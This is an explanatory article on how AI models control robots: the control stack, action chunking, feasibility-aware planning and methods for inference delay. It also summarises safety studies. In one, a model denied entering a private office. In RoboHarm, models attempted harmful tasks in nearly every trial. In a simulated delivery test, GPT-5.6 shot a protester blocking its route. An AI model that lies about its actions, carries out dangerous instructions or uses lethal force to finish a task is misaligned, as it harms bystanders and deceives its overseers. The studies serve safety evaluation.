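# How AI Decisions Become Physical Actions: Reliability in Robots and Weapons Systems

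## From an instruction to a physical effect

For decades, factory robots have repeated motions that engineers programmed. Since about 2023, developers have also used large neural networks to choose a robot's motions from camera images and a written instruction, so that one robot can attempt tasks nobody programmed individually. Such a network outputs a list of numbers or a line of text. Before anything moves, other programs must turn that output into motor torques, and the motors, gears and sensors must behave as those programs assume. A robot can therefore fail at a task even when the model chose the correct action. For this reason, *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), measures task completion by the effects on objects, not by whether a model produced a plausible sequence of actions.

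### The path of one instruction

Suppose a person tells a robot with an arm and a gripper to "put the cup on the shelf". In many current systems, the instruction goes first to a planner, a model that breaks the task into steps: find the cup, grasp it, carry it to the shelf, let go. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a system at Google DeepMind. One model determines the steps from what the cameras show, sends them to a second model that moves the robot, and tracks progress until the task is done. Planning is slower than the stages that follow. Large language models can take several seconds to answer, and the faster planners make about one decision a second.

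The second model is the policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into its next commands. In recent research it is often a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain how developers make one: they take a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work until it puts out robot actions. Its inputs are the camera images, the instruction and the measured positions of the joints. Its output is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands from a single computation:

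$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+K-1}]$$

Each *a* is one command, such as a target position for the gripper and how far it should open, and *K* is the number of commands in the chunk. The robot doesn't have to execute all of them. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the robot executes five commands from a chunk of ten before it switches to a newer chunk. The paper calls the number of commands executed the execution horizon.

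Vision-language-action models (VLAs) output actions in chunks, so a robot can receive commands more often than the model runs. According to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), current VLAs produce 10 to 50 actions per computation, and one well-known model, π0, runs only once every 500 milliseconds. The robot still receives up to 50 commands a second.

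Each command then goes to a controller, a fast conventional program that turns a target position or speed into motor torque. Arms often need commands more frequently than the policy supplies them, so software fills the gaps. In *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), the policy issues 25 commands a second and the arm takes 125, so simple interpolation divides each command into five smaller steps. The controller compares each joint's measured angle with its target and corrects the torque, typically about 1,000 times a second. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes an arm that receives commands and returns measurements of joint position, velocity and torque 1,000 times a second.

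The motor electronics sit below the controller and switch the supply voltage on and off in very short pulses. The width of the pulses regulates the current, which produces the torque. *Robotic Demands on On-Board Data Processing* (Bahls, Bihler and colleagues, 2019) puts this innermost loop at 20,000 to 100,000 cycles a second. The actuator, a motor with its gears, electronics and sensors, is at the end of the chain and moves the joint. Sensors in the joints send the new angle to the controller, and cameras send images of the new scene to the policy, which computes its next chunk.

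| Stage | What it produces for the cup task | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | "Grasp the cup" | Once every one to several seconds |
| Policy, computing a chunk | The next 10 to 50 commands | A few times a second |
| Policy, issuing commands | One target position for the gripper | 20 to 50 a second |
| Joint controller | A torque for each joint | About 1,000 a second (range 500 to 10,000) |
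| Motor electronics | Voltage pulses that regulate current | 20,000 to 100,000 a second |

In the half second between two computations of a model like π0, the robot may carry out 25 commands, while the joint controller may run 500 times and the motor electronics at least 10,000 times. Individual robots can have different rates from those in the table. The robots in *ENPIRE* (2026) have a policy that issues 30 commands a second and joint controllers that run only 100 times a second. The humanoid in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has a policy that sets joint targets 200 times a second and another neural network that runs 1,000 times a second to handle balance and coordination.

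### General-purpose models as robot controllers

A VLA outputs motion directly. Developers can also connect a robot to a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude, which controls it by writing programs or calling tools. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares the robot to other tools these models already use, such as calculators and web search.

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to control two simulated robot arms without a vision-language-action (VLA) model in between. The system sends GPT-6 Astra three camera images and the measured state of the arms. The model replies by calling a "move" tool with a target position for a gripper, and ordinary planning code works out how the arm gets there.

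How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on the type of command it gives. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested several general-purpose models with different kinds of access to the same robots. Models that had to specify each small movement of a simulated arm completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA) that handled the motion, although the combination scored below the VLA alone on tasks the VLA could already do.

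The newest models in those tests date from the first half of 2026, and later ones have done better. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compares four of these later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Three had nearly perfect scores for following instructions, but all four scored lowest on general manipulation, which involves grasping and moving things. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's score on a benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100, mostly by giving the model a fuller history and better depth information. They did not change the model itself, which suggests that much of the earlier weakness lay in the software around it.

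### Open and closed loops

Under open-loop control, a machine carries out its commands without using measurements of their effect. A toaster on a timer, for example, keeps heating even if the bread is burning. Under closed-loop control, measurements of the result change the next command, as when a thermostat switches off a heater.

A robot that executes action chunks combines closed-loop and open-loop control. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that varies the hardware settings of simulated robots, gives the timing for one VLA. The robot begins a new action from the measured position of its arm every 50 milliseconds, but the network processes new camera images only once per eight-action chunk, or every 400 milliseconds. The robot is therefore closed-loop throughout with respect to its own joints, but open-loop with respect to the cup for 400 milliseconds at a time. If someone nudges the cup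 in that interval, the arm will still move accurately to the cup's old position.

The longer a robot moves open-loop, without new feedback, the greater the risk. Figure notes that most humanoid demonstrations replay motions planned in advance with little feedback, and that the robots fail when an object shifts. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the planning code occasionally returned an unstable path. The arm finished each motion before the model received another image, so one such path swept the arm across the whole table. When the team stopped every motion after about 0.8 seconds and sent the model new images, the average score rose from 34.7 to 38.0, and the score on tasks that require precision rose from 9.4 to 25.0. Scores fell slightly on two of the five task groups.

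Speed worsens the trade-off because a faster arm travels further between checks. In *VOLT* (2026), a paper on robots that work faster than the people who taught them, the fastest setting saved little time. The arm could no longer follow its targets closely, and the robot lost much of the time it had gained by having to redo its mistakes.

### Faults, failures and hazards

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though everyday speech may call all three "failures". The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

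Suppose a loose screw lets the robot's wrist camera tilt by two degrees. The loose screw is the fault, the resulting wrong estimate of the cup's position is the error, and the gripper closing on air is the failure. If the robot relies on a different camera, the fault stays dormant and nobody notices it.

A hazard is a state that can lead to a loss, such as an injury or a broken machine, and it depends on the surroundings as much as on the robot. According to a column on software safety in Communications of the ACM, a hazard can exist without any component failing. For example, a child's hand on the shelf is a hazard even when the arm is working perfectly. A failure may also endanger nothing, as when the arm misses a grasp over an empty table.

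Reliability and safety differ for the same reason. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, so a machine can have either one without the other. During an experiment that Anthropic describes, a robot dog did as instructed and sped towards a group of programmers until the organizer grabbed it and switched it off. Nobody was hurt, but the robot was unsafe even though every part of it had worked. The arms in *ENPIRE* show the opposite case. They run unattended at eight stations, and their controllers limit the force they can apply, so an arm that hits something in the wrong way stalls instead of pushing on, and the task fails without damage to the hardware.

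The robot dog could also be said to have failed, because its instruction took no account of the people in front of it. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. This matters in practice because tests normally compare a machine with its specification and will not reveal that the specification is dangerous. In the Communications of the ACM column, an engineer reports having seen hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, none of which arose from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is one person's experience, not a survey, and it mostly concerns conventional software. Neural networks add another difficulty, because nobody writes down in full what they should do in each situation.

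### Why a physical error differs from a software error

When an ordinary program goes wrong, a programmer can often stop it, restore an earlier copy of the data and run it again. A robot's actions normally can't be undone. Some digital actions, such as a payment to a fraudster, are also final.

The physical world keeps changing while a model computes. Berman and colleagues estimate that a model balancing a four-legged robot by direct commands to its joints would need to issue about 83 commands a second. The models they tested issued one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers had to freeze the simulator between commands to test the models' skill at all. A real robot cannot be frozen mid-fall. Robot arms on a fixed base tolerate delay better because they do not have to balance, but Wen and colleagues found that a delay of 100 milliseconds still cut success on one simulated task with a slowly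 moving target from 71.5% to 40.5%.

Physical errors also have lasting effects. The column in Communications of the ACM points out that software by itself only releases bits, and that physical harm usually requires physical energy. Once a motor supplies that energy, a mistake can break the cup or send it rolling under a cabinet, and the rest of the plan no longer fits the room. Gao and colleagues make the same point about failed attempts in general, which can break things or leave the robot partway through a plan it can no longer finish. Someone then has to clear up before the robot can try again, so each attempt uses time, equipment and often human labor.

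The cause of a failure can be hard to establish afterwards. If the gripper closes without securing the cup, the estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the motion may have come too late, and all three can look the same on video. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes failures of robots in use as costly, difficult to diagnose and often irreversible. It argues that better training alone will not prevent them, because a robot in an ordinary home or shop will eventually meet a situation its training did not cover.

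An automated weapon has the same stages as the robot with the cup. Sensors supply readings, software identifies and selects a target, controllers steer a launcher or a missile, and an electrical signal starts a rocket motor or sets off a warhead. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets after activation without further human action. In the column in Communications of the ACM, the weapon controller, whether human or computer, is in the same loop as a pilot or a driver, and friendly fire follows when the controller mistakes friendly troops for the enemy. The last stage differs from a household robot's because there may be a few seconds to correct or abort after a launch, if the design permits it, and no time after a detonation.

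## Turning plans into steps a robot can carry out

A plan can make sense to a person and still be impossible for the robot that receives it. "Take the cup from the back of the cupboard" works only if the robot's arm reaches that far, its gripper fits between the other cups and its camera can see past them. A language model's training text describes how people fetch cups, but doesn't include this robot's arm length or where it is standing.

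Some planners also depend on information that no physical robot has. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators in which a planner can request all the bread in the house and get a list of locations, or jump directly to a table. A plan that relies on such tools works in the simulator but fails in a real kitchen, where the robot has to move around and look. In the paper's own system, the planner starts with only a list of the furniture and has to find everything else through the camera.

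Robots' Last Exam, a simulated benchmark released in November 2026, suggests how much a robot's body restricts what a planner can do. Nine general-purpose models attempted 16 complete jobs in settings such as cafés, warehouses and laboratories. When the models controlled free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one, according to *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report. When they had to control a simulated Astribot S1, whose two arms have the usual limits on movement, none of the nine finished any.

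### Usefulness times the chance of success

SayCan, a method that Google researchers published in 2022, was an early way of tying plans to ability. The robot has a fixed library of skills, such as "go to the table" or "pick up the cup". For each skill, a language model estimates how likely it is to be the right next step for the instruction. Another model, which has learned by trial and error, estimates the chance that the skill will succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplies the two estimates:

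$$\text{score}(\text{skill}) = p(\text{skill is useful} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{current state})$$

The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds it to the list of completed steps and scores every skill again.

Suppose the robot is across the room from the cup. The language model gives "pick up the cup" a usefulness of 0.6, but the chance of success from that distance is only 0.05, so the score is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. "Go to the table" has a usefulness of 0.3 and a chance of success of 0.95, so its score is 0.285. The robot therefore goes to the table. Picking up the cup is now feasible, and it gets the highest score in the next round.

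This rule evaluates only the next step, so the robot may choose a skill that is useful and very likely to succeed but leaves it unable to finish the task.

### The chance that a whole sequence succeeds

Agia describes two methods that estimate the chance of success for a whole sequence. STAP, short for "sequencing task-agnostic policies", coordinates a given list of skills. Each skill comes with a learned function, *Q*, which estimates the chance of success for one way of performing the skill in one situation. Another model, *T*, predicts the situation that the skill will leave behind. In simplified form, the planner looks for the choices that maximize the product over all *H* steps:

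$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \; \prod_{k=1}^{H} Q_k(s_k, a_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = T_k(s_k, a_k)$$

Here *s* is the state before a step and *a* is the way the robot performs it, such as the angle of a grasp. The estimates can be multiplied because each one is conditional on the earlier steps having worked.

To see the difference from SayCan, suppose the robot must put the cup on a shelf with another shelf just above it. It can grasp the cup from above or from the side. The grasp from above is easier, but the gripper then sticks up over the rim and will not fit between the shelves. With invented but plausible numbers, the chances are:

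| Way of grasping | Step 1: grasp | Step 2: carry | Step 3: place | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From above | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| From the side | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

If the language model rates both grasps as equally useful, SayCan's rule selects the one from above, because 0.95 is higher than 0.80. The robot then arrives at the shelf with a cup it cannot put down there. A runtime monitor might detect the problem at that point, but the robot would still have to set the cup down somewhere and grasp it again. A planner that multiplies across all three steps chooses the harder grasp at the start, because only that grasp lets the robot finish the task.

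Text2Motion extends the idea to written instructions. A language model proposes sequences of skills, and the STAP calculation checks whether the robot can physically carry them out. The language model can write several complete plans, and the system picks the one most likely to succeed. If none is feasible, the system builds a plan one step at a time, scoring each candidate step on how useful it is and how feasible it is after the previous steps. The language model also turns the instruction into a goal that software can check, such as "cup on shelf", so the planner can stop once the goal is met. Agia concludes from experiments on simulated tabletop tasks that such feasibility checks are necessary whenever the geometry of one step affects another.

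These methods depend on accurate estimates, and small errors compound over a long task. If a planner estimates that each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, it will predict a 60% chance for the whole task. If the true figure per step is 90%, the task will succeed only 35% of the time. The estimates are least reliable in situations unlike those in training, so Text2Motion screens out skills in unfamiliar situations.

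Long tasks remain difficult for newer systems, too. Robots' Last Exam split the work into short tasks, each with its starting state already prepared, and Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80. Its best result on the complete jobs was five of 16.

### Control by generated code

STAP and Text2Motion choose from a library of pretrained skills. General-purpose models can also write new programs for a robot. The model receives a description of the available functions, such as returning a camera image, moving a hand to a position or closing the fingers, and writes code that calls them. Once the program starts, the robot does not have to wait for the model before every movement. The program can also respond to measurements, for example by lowering the hand until a force sensor registers contact and then closing the fingers.

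Berman and colleagues compared having models write control programs with having them set motor commands directly on a simulated four-legged robot. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote Python programs that balanced the robot for nearly two seconds, about as well as the best Claude models' programs did. Both did far worse when they set the motor commands themselves. Even when writing programs, no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

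The same researchers also tested planning without feedback. They gave a model a map of an L-shaped hallway, and it had to write every movement command before the robot set off. Most attempts failed at first, but results improved after a few practice runs on the same hallway. On a longer course, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned one sequence and were not yet general planners.

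Models have quickly become better at programming robots. In August 2025, in the experiment where a robot dog nearly ran into one of the teams, Anthropic asked employees who were not robotics experts to program the dog. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks that the teams had completed. They add that language models are still far from solving robotics.

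### A humanoid test in November 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, ran a larger test of control by code in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It gave nine models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced.

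The evaluation covered ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, where the room, lighting and details such as the melody to play or the shelf to reach were different. An episode scored 100 for full success and less for partial progress, and the overall score was the average of the ten task scores.

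Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. The other six models scored between 29.1 and 48.2. These scores are higher than the success rates because they include partial credit. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Fable 5.2 in 43 and Sol in 41.

Results varied far more between tasks than between models. All nine models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving any of the packages in the way. Most played the full melody on a toy piano in most episodes, and Astra also succeeded every time at adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

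The failures were concentrated in tasks that require grasping. Laurente-Ticong reports that in every successful attempt to move a box to a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. That method doesn't work for a shirt. In an extra test, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. The models had the relevant information but could not reliably turn it into a gentle enough movement.

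Better software around a model can improve its performance without changing the model itself. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve, a company that tests robots, in which GPT-6 Astra used two physical arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust movement speed and send several commands at once, and it succeeded in all ten. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. Ten attempts per version is a small sample, but the savings in time and cost are large.

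### Errors of perception and errors of judgment

A robot can also go wrong before it tries to grasp anything, through an error of perception or of judgment. In a perception error, the model misreads the scene, for example by mistaking a reflection for the real object. In a judgment error, it reads the scene correctly but chooses a bad action. Better cameras or more informative images may fix a perception error, but they will not help a model that sees a hazard and goes ahead anyway.

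Berman and colleagues saw clear perception errors when models controlled a physical robot dog. Grok 4.1 Fast had to find a table. It detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can but misjudged it as safely off to one side. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of meters.

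To find out how much perception limits performance, the researchers gave models extra visual information. Depth maps and colored outlines of objects made little difference to how well the models controlled a simulated arm. Every model did better with a much simpler aid, a red cross that it could move over the image from the gripper's camera to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. With this tool, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Without it, the model evidently had a workable plan for many of those tasks but could not locate objects precisely enough.

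*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined how such misunderstandings affect safety. It tested the five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both as written descriptions and as simulations in which the models controlled a robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest current Claude model, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

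The models answered well in writing, so the researchers could rule out the simplest explanation, that the models did not know what safe behavior would be. They largely had trouble recognizing from camera images and robot data that a dangerous situation had arisen. Trouble with recognition does not explain all the results, because in 62 of 100 simulations Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

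Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the percentages do not indicate how often a robot would behave this way in ordinary use. They mainly conclude that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safe a model will be in a robot, and that even smaller models can cause harm there.

Judgment errors are easier to isolate when the instruction itself is to do something dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes Robocurve's RoboHarm test of September 2026, in which models with two physical arms received instructions such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or a power bank into a pot of water. On tasks other than one that involved stabbing a baby doll, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the harmful action in 158 of 160 trials. Fable refused to stab the doll in all 20 of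 its trials, while Astra never refused that task on safety grounds. Astra refused on safety grounds only twice, once on the power bank task and once on a task that involved putting a can of compressed air on a burner.

Robocurve counted completed tasks separately from attempts. Astra completed 60 of the 97 harmful tasks it attempted, and Fable completed 34 of 80. MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model (VLA), completed only 6 of 71. Robocurve attributes that low rate to a lack of ability, so it isn't evidence that the model is safer. Physical limits also prevented some harm, as 25 of the 300 trials ended because an arm overheated. Developers are trying to eliminate both lack of ability and overheating, so neither is a dependable safeguard.

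Models can also differ greatly in judgment when they face the same scene. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools, and instructed them only to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued with the delivery. Gemini 4 Neon used the gun in a different scene, in which a worker at the warehouse was being beaten by a man. It shot the man in 20 of its 30 runs. The other three models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, never shot anyone.

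### Whether planning or execution is the weaker link

In March 2026, Agia wrote that robots' perception and planning had advanced rapidly while general-purpose manipulation had lagged behind. Most tests from the following autumn fit that description. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra's ranking depended on the mix of tasks. Astra excelled at tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled with tasks that required precision. The best specialized robot models had the opposite strengths.

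The boundary between planning and execution is not always clear. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report on another simulated benchmark, describes a model that correctly identified a cooking pot but grasped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the testers added a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the robot lifted it steadily with both arms. The arms were already capable of the movement, but the model lacked practical knowledge that people rarely need to write down.

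The July 2026 study by Mi and colleagues allows a closer comparison because it tested the same planner in simulation and on a physical robot. The planner is a fairly small vision-language model that chooses actions such as "go to the table", "pick up" or "ask the user". In simulation, 53 of the 100 episodes examined failed. The planner confused one object with another in 25 of the failures, left out a necessary action in 17 and lost track of what it had already done in nine. The remaining two had other causes.

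On a physical robot with two arms and wheels, the same planner used π0.5, a VLA, for picking, placing, opening and closing. The robot completed 47 of 60 episodes, or 78.3%. It succeeded every time when it had to pick out one object among similar ones, compared with 33.9% on this type of task in simulation. Confusion between objects, the most common problem in simulation, therefore did not prevent success in those physical trials, but the scenes were different, so the two figures do not show that the planner's perception is better in reality. The success rate was 80% on tasks that involved opening and closing furniture, and 55% on tasks with deliberately vague instructions, which also took the most steps.

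On the physical robot, the VLA carried out only 85.3% of 600 individual skills, so about one in seven failed. At that rate, a task that requires four skills in a row, such as opening a microwave, picking up bread, putting it inside and closing the door, would succeed only 53% of the time without retries. Mi and colleagues' planner can make up for some of these failures because it receives a report after each one and can choose another action. This helps explain why the complete system did better than 53%.

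General-purpose models that have to handle objects are currently worse at execution than at planning. The most direct evidence is the humanoid test, in which the same models that navigated perfectly could not load a washing machine. When a specialized policy controls the movements, planning mistakes account for more of the remaining failures, and the knife and toaster experiments suggest that these mistakes can be more dangerous than execution mistakes.

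The balance may also change soon. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells robot evaluations, found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds of success over the next three months. In those same three months, the share of tasks on five long-running benchmarks that the best policy completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%.

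## Moving while the model is still computing

A policy needs time to turn camera images into commands, and the scene can change before it finishes. Researchers measure this lag as the inference delay, the number of control periods that pass between the moment the policy receives an observation and the moment its new chunk is ready. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, define it as

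$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\delta}{\Delta t} \right\rfloor$$

Here δ is the time from observation to finished chunk, including any network time, and Δt is the control period. The brackets round the result down, so a model that finishes within one control period has a delay of zero.

At 50 commands a second, the control period is 20 milliseconds. If a chunk takes 273 milliseconds to compute, 273 / 20 = 13.65, which rounds down to give a *d* of 13. Suppose the cup is now on a conveyor belt that moves at 0.5 meters a second. It travels 0.5 × 0.273 meters, or about 14 centimeters, before the new commands are ready. A gripper that aims for the cup's position in the image will close behind the cup.

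A robot that relies on a distant server and a 4G connection could well face a delay of 273 milliseconds. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, lists estimates for the VLA π0 at 50 commands a second:

| Where the model runs | Connection | Time per chunk | Inference delay *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center chip (B100) beside the robot | None | 3.2 ms | 0 |
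| Consumer graphics card (RTX 4090) | None | 31.1 ms | 1 |
| Computer on the robot (Jetson Thor) | None | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| Nearby server (B100) | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 |
| Nearby server (B100) | 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 |
| Nearby server (B100) | 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| Fast cloud server (B100) | Wired | 23.4 ms | 1 |
| Slow cloud server (B100) | 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 |

These estimates are calculated from what each chip could achieve in theory, and measured times tend to be longer. Black and colleagues cite 46 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 for the first part of π0's computation alone. In *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), Physical Intelligence, which develops π0 and its successor π0.5, reports a total delay of 139 milliseconds for a mobile robot with a wired connection to its server. The model took 97 milliseconds and the network 21, and most of the rest was image resizing and other processing.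 At 50 commands a second, the delay is six control periods.

### Pausing between chunks

The simplest way to handle delay is synchronous execution, in which the robot executes part of a chunk, holds still while the model computes the next one, and then continues. Physical Intelligence used this method for π0 and π0.5 because a robot that starts every chunk from rest can't jerk from one motion into another.

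The pauses take a lot of time. A robot that executes 25 commands, or half a second of motion, and then waits 100 milliseconds stands still for a sixth of the task. If the wait grows to 300 milliseconds, it stands still for three-eighths.

Pauses can also cause mistakes. The people who recorded the training demonstrations did not stop every half second, so each pause puts the policy in a situation that its training data does not contain. For example, a half-lifted cup swings differently when the gripper stops and starts. Some robots, such as one that is balancing or catching something, cannot pause at all.

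### Switching without a plan

Under asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. In the naive version, the robot switches to the new chunk as soon as the model finishes computing it. The motion never stops, but the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one because the two were computed at different times.

Black and colleagues illustrate this with an arm that has to get past an obstacle. The old chunk takes the arm over the top. While the arm is rising, the model computes a new chunk that takes it underneath. Either route would work, but when the new chunk arrives seven control periods later, the next command is far below the arm's current position. The arm then accelerates violently, in a motion unlike any in the policy's training data.

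Averaging the two chunks, a method known as temporal ensembling, makes the jump smaller. It can also produce a worse path than either chunk: if one goes over an obstacle and the other goes under it, the average leads into the obstacle.

Agouzoul attributes other problems to naive switching besides jumps. The new chunk is based on a stale observation, as with the cup that has moved 14 centimeters along the belt. The robot also moves open-loop within each chunk, so it cannot respond if someone nudges the cup.

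### Real-time chunking

Real-time chunking (RTC), a method Black and colleagues published in June 2025, is meant to prevent jumps between chunks. It requires no retraining and works with policies that generate a chunk by refining random numbers over several rounds, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Many current VLAs, including π0.5, generate chunks this way.

Suppose a chunk has 16 commands, numbered 0 to 15, and the delay is four control periods. The robot has executed five commands since the last computation began, so 11 commands from the old chunk remain. RTC then starts computing the new chunk while the robot continues with the old one.

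The robot will execute four of the remaining commands before the new chunk is ready, so RTC freezes commands 0 to 3 of the new chunk at the values of those four. Since the delay is not known in advance, the program records recent delays and uses the longest as its estimate.

Next, the model fills in the rest of the chunk to agree with the frozen part. Black and colleagues compare this to inpainting, in which an image generator fills a hole in a photograph to match its surroundings. In each round of refinement, RTC estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference.

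Freezing alone turned out to be too weak, especially when the delay was short. With only one or two fixed commands to match, the model could still switch from "over the obstacle" to "under it" directly afterwards. RTC therefore also compares the later commands with the old chunk, but gives them less and less weight. With *K* commands in a chunk and *s* commands executed since the last computation began, the weight of command *i* is:

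$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i < d \\[4pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & \text{if } d \le i < K-s \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } i \ge K-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{K-s-i}{K-s-d+1}$$

In the example, commands 0 to 3 have a weight of 1. The weight then falls to 0.71 for command 4, 0.19 for command 7 and 0.01 for command 10. Commands 11 to 15 have a weight of 0 because the old chunk did not reach that far. The robot's immediate motion therefore stays consistent, while the model can still change later commands in response to new images.

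RTC requires *s* to be at least *d* and at most *K* − *d*, so the delay can't exceed half the chunk. For a policy that outputs one second of motion at a time, the maximum delay is half a second.

### Lighting a match with a delay of 300 milliseconds

Black and colleagues tested RTC on a two-armed robot controlled by π0.5, which produced commands in chunks of 50, each covering one second of motion. The normal delay was about six control periods. To imitate larger models or distant servers, they also added 100 or 200 milliseconds, which raised the delay to about 11 or 16 periods. The robot attempted six tasks, including folding laundry, making a bed and plugging in an Ethernet cable, with ten attempts for each method and delay.

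The hardest test of precision was lighting a candle. The robot had 40 seconds to pick up a match and a matchbox, strike the match, light the candle and drop the match in a bowl, and it could not retry a failed step. With RTC, it completed the task even when the delay exceeded 300 milliseconds, more than 30% of the chunk. Across all the delays, it scored much higher on this task with RTC than when it paused between chunks.

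The researchers also measured throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time taken. RTC's throughput did not fall as the delay grew, while the pausing robot's fell steadily. RTC's lead was statistically significant only with the added delays. Temporal ensembling could not run with 100 milliseconds of added delay, because the arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

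RTC is faster partly because it does not pause. But the robot also finished its tasks sooner with RTC when the researchers subtracted the pauses from the other method's time. This supports the idea that pauses lead to mistakes, which the robot then spends time correcting.

These results are less informative about moving objects. A match, a pillow or a dish stays where it is until the robot touches it, so an image from a third of a second ago is usually still accurate. RTC makes successive chunks agree, but does not update the image. On the conveyor belt, it would give the arm a smooth path to a place the cup has left, unless the policy had learned to predict the belt's motion. In *VLALagBench*, a delay of only 100 milliseconds caused many more failures with a slowly moving target.

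### Three other ways to handle delay

RTC also lengthens the delay it is meant to handle, because comparing the chunks takes extra computing. In the physical tests, it raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, an increase of about one control period. Agouzoul describes three later methods that avoid most of this extra computing by doing more work in training.

**Training with simulated delay.** During training, the program picks a random delay, counted in commands, and gives the policy that many commands from a recorded demonstration as fixed. It measures the policy's error only on the commands that follow. The policy learns to continue smoothly from commands it can no longer change, so the robot needs no extra computation when it runs. Physical Intelligence released this version of RTC in December 2025 and used it to demonstrate a robot making espresso.

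**Predicting the robot's future state.** A method called VLASH works out where the robot will be when the new chunk is ready. If each command is a small displacement, the program can add the commands that the robot is about to execute to its current position:

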